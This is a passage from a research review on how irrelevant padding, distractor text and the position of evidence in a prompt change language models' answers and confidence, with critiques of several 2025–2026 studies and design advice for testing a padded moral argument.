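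These figures overstate the effect of order because models often gave a diagnosis before seeing all the facts, and a model that stops after ten facts has seen different facts in the two versions. When the model waited for all the shuffled facts both times, the outcome differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of pairs for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, almost always answered before seeing them all, which left only seven cases to compare.

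In those same pairs, the models gave similar probabilities to the ten diagnoses in both orders. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two orders ranged from 0.009 to 0.044, on a scale from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap.

Even a divergence this small can reflect a large change in belief. On a question with two possible answers, a drop from 80% to 68% gives a divergence of only about 0.009, and a drop from 80% to 52% gives about 0.045. A dilution effect that lowered agreement from 80% to 74% would give 0.0025. The standard by which the models' beliefs counted as similar was therefore too loose to detect dilution of that size.

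The experiment still shows why a verdict is a poor measure of degree of belief. A verdict can flip when a model's belief falls only from 51% to 49%, and in MedEVM it also depended on how readily the model committed to an answer. A model answering a moral question can't usually wait for more facts, but it can decline to take a side. Padding could make it decline more often without changing how it weighs the reasons, so researchers should record refusals separately.

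The effect of irrelevant evidence can also depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence significantly changed confidence calculated from token probabilities, but not confidence the model stated in words or confidence estimated from repeated answers.

### Scenery around a law exam question

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) studied how models cope with people who have no lawyer and bury the important facts in a long story. They padded 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams, with descriptions of beautiful scenery that contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now dated.

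In one layout, the question stayed in one piece, with a block of 10 or 30 filler sentences before it and another after it. In the other, two filler sentences separated each sentence of the question and each answer choice from the next. Lou and Shin report that accuracy generally fell in both layouts, that the ranking of the models changed, and that the same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. They show each model's accuracy only in graphs. With 100 questions, an accuracy score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the changes in ranking could easily be due to chance.

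Interleaving ought to be harder for a model, because it has to sort the text sentence by sentence instead of finding one block. But the comparison can't show which layout does more harm, because the two contained different amounts of filler. A question with five sentences and four answer choices has eight gaps, which hold 16 filler sentences, while the block layout always used 20 or 60. The block layout also can't separate the effects of filler before and after the question, because it always included both.

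Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks from the block layout so that models couldn't use formatting to find the question. If the original questions kept their line breaks, removing them could account for part of the fall. A padded moral argument would often resemble the interleaved version, with weak points scattered among good ones, but its author would probably keep the paragraph breaks.

### Before or after the question

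The best evidence on position comes from *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026). Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly, along with a note that named a wrong answer. Some notes made only this claim, while others followed it with a persuasive false argument or with everyday sentences such as "A good soup often tastes better on the second day". The table shows the error rates for one wording of the prompt. Without a note, the model was wrong 0.9% of the time.

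| Contents of the note | In the system prompt | Before the question | After the answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 13.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Claim and false argument | 59.2% | 61.5% | 37.4% |
| Claim and unrelated sentences | 7.4% | 5.6% | 10.8% |

The unrelated sentences made the claim less persuasive in all three positions. They removed about 60% of its effect when the claim came before the question and 30% when it came after the options. Random guessing can't explain this, because it would have increased errors on questions that the model almost never missed. Perhaps a note that gives an answer and then discusses soup makes its writer look unreliable. The unrelated sentences also always followed the claim, so they separated it from the rest of the prompt.

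This result looks more like dilution than most of the results for language models, but Ni added the unrelated sentences to a bare claim, not to the false argument. Zhao and colleagues added meaningless text to an argument, and their smaller model became more likely to accept that argument. The direction of the effect may depend on the model, the type of filler or whether there is an argument to dilute.

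Position mattered most for the argument, which misled the model far more often before the question than after the options. The bare claim misled it slightly more often when it came last. A different wording of the prompt produced the same pattern, with error rates for the argument of 67.2% before the question and 40.4% after the options. The gap was smaller (73.1% and 63.6%) on questions that the model sometimes got wrong by itself, which are more like hard moral cases.

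Text after a question can also make a model less likely to answer that question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models performed worse when irrelevant documents followed the question. It found the largest drop with unrelated chat history, because models tended to answer the last message instead. A test of padding should therefore put the question last. Otherwise, a fall in agreement might only mean that the model did not answer the question about Maya.

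In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), irrelevant text usually made models less likely to answer "yes" to questions about images. If the same happens with moral questions, padding will seem to lower agreement whenever "yes" means agreeing. Researchers could check for this by reversing the question half the time and asking whether it was wrong for Maya to break her promise.

### Whether models still neglect the middle

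In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that language models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt and often missed it in the middle. Later results are mixed. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that models did not generally neglect the middle instructions in lists of up to ten. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations and found no penalty for the middle in prompts of ten items (about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens), but signs of a penalty with 30 items.

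Models can neglect the middle of a long prompt, but when position matters, the middle isn't always the worst place. The models in *TimeStampEval* (2025) had the most trouble finding passages in the last third of a transcript, though weaker models accounted for most of this effect. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which tested questions about images, the first passage had an advantage, but moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end changed whether the middle or the last passage did worse.

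Those tests measured whether models could find or follow something, not whether it persuaded them. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) comes closer to measuring persuasion. Models read ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative. The negative review influenced the models more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle, especially the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. But this review contradicted the others, whereas a weak point in a padded argument supports the same side as the strong one.

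Reasoning models may be less sensitive to the order of evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared prompts that put correct evidence before or after conflicting evidence, and the difference in results between the two orders was generally smaller for reasoning models.

Even a clear preference for early evidence may be small. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one strong piece of evidence to different positions in an otherwise identical prompt. One classifier that gave fairly accurate probabilities had a bias of about 1 deciban, a factor of 1.26 in the odds, which would turn a belief of 80% into about 83% or 76%.

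### Where to put the friend's book

A padded version of Maya's argument might be only five or six sentences long, so there is little reason to expect a model to miss the point about the man's life because it is in the middle. A small model would be more likely to miss it if it were buried in several pages of trivia.

Ni's results also suggest that the whole argument will have more influence when placed before the question than after it. This hypothesis is reasonable to test but not yet reliable, because the evidence for it comes from one model and from false arguments about factual questions.

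None of these experiments shows whether mentioning the friend's book would weaken the argument more before or after the point about the man's life. Lopes's step-by-step version of averaging predicts lower agreement when the weak point comes last. The resetting that Albertazzi and colleagues found in people predicts the same for the green door. The experiments on position can't test either prediction, because they moved a whole note, the useful information or a piece of opposing evidence rather than the padding alone.

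A weak point placed last also separates the strong reason from the question. One sentence probably won't matter much, but 30 might. A researcher could estimate the effect of this separation by replacing the weak point with irrelevant text of the same length in both positions. If agreement falls by the same amount when the irrelevant text comes last, the weakness of the point didn't cause the fall.
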